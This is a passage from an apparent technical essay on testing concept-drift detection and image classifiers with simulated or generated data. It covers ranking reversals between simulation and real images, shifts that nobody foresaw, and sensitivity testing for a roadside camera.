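On average, the methods rank in the same order in the simulation and on real images, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the ranking is preserved. But the ensemble's average lead shrinks from 27 percentage points in the simulation to 1 on real images, and the ranking reverses in fog, rain and twilight. A developer who used the simulation to choose a method for rainy roads would have picked the one that does worse on real images. Even a generator whose overall ranking looks realistic therefore needs a separate check for each condition.

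The comparison also lacks a withheld later period and any measure of detection delays or false alarms. So do Dünkel and colleagues' comparison with weather photographs and Kar and colleagues' comparison with After Effects. *NeurBench* and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* take the first step of the test by basing generated drift on real data.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

One objection is that a generator can't produce a change its developers didn't think of. If they fitted it before cargo bikes appeared, they would have had no images of them from which to build q_t. Kar and colleagues likewise describe their 20 corruptions as a starting set that leaves out many possible changes. Larger generative models may not solve this problem. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that driving world models often do well on familiar data but degrade sharply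 under distribution shift, so their images may be least reliable for the conditions that most need testing.

Researchers can still use a generator to measure how sensitive a system is to changes they specify. In the procedure from *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, they fit a generator to the data, choose a type and size of shift, test the model on the generated data, and repeat for other types and sizes. For the roadside camera, they might find that a monitor raises an alarm when dust blocks 12% of the light, and that accuracy becomes unacceptable at 20%. The authority could use these figures without knowing how fast the dust will build up.

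The procedure assumes that the features it changes keep the same relation to the features it leaves unchanged. That assumption could fail if the dust comes from roadworks that also bring more lorries. The authority would then have to name the roadworks as a separate change and test it together with the dust.

Developers can also prepare for unknown vehicles by treating a known class as novel. For example, they could train the classifier without motorcycles, then add motorcycles to the stream at the rate planned for cargo bikes. Repeating this with each of the five classes would give a range of detection delays. A new vehicle might resemble a known class more closely than any of the five resembles the others, so it could take longer to detect than any of them.
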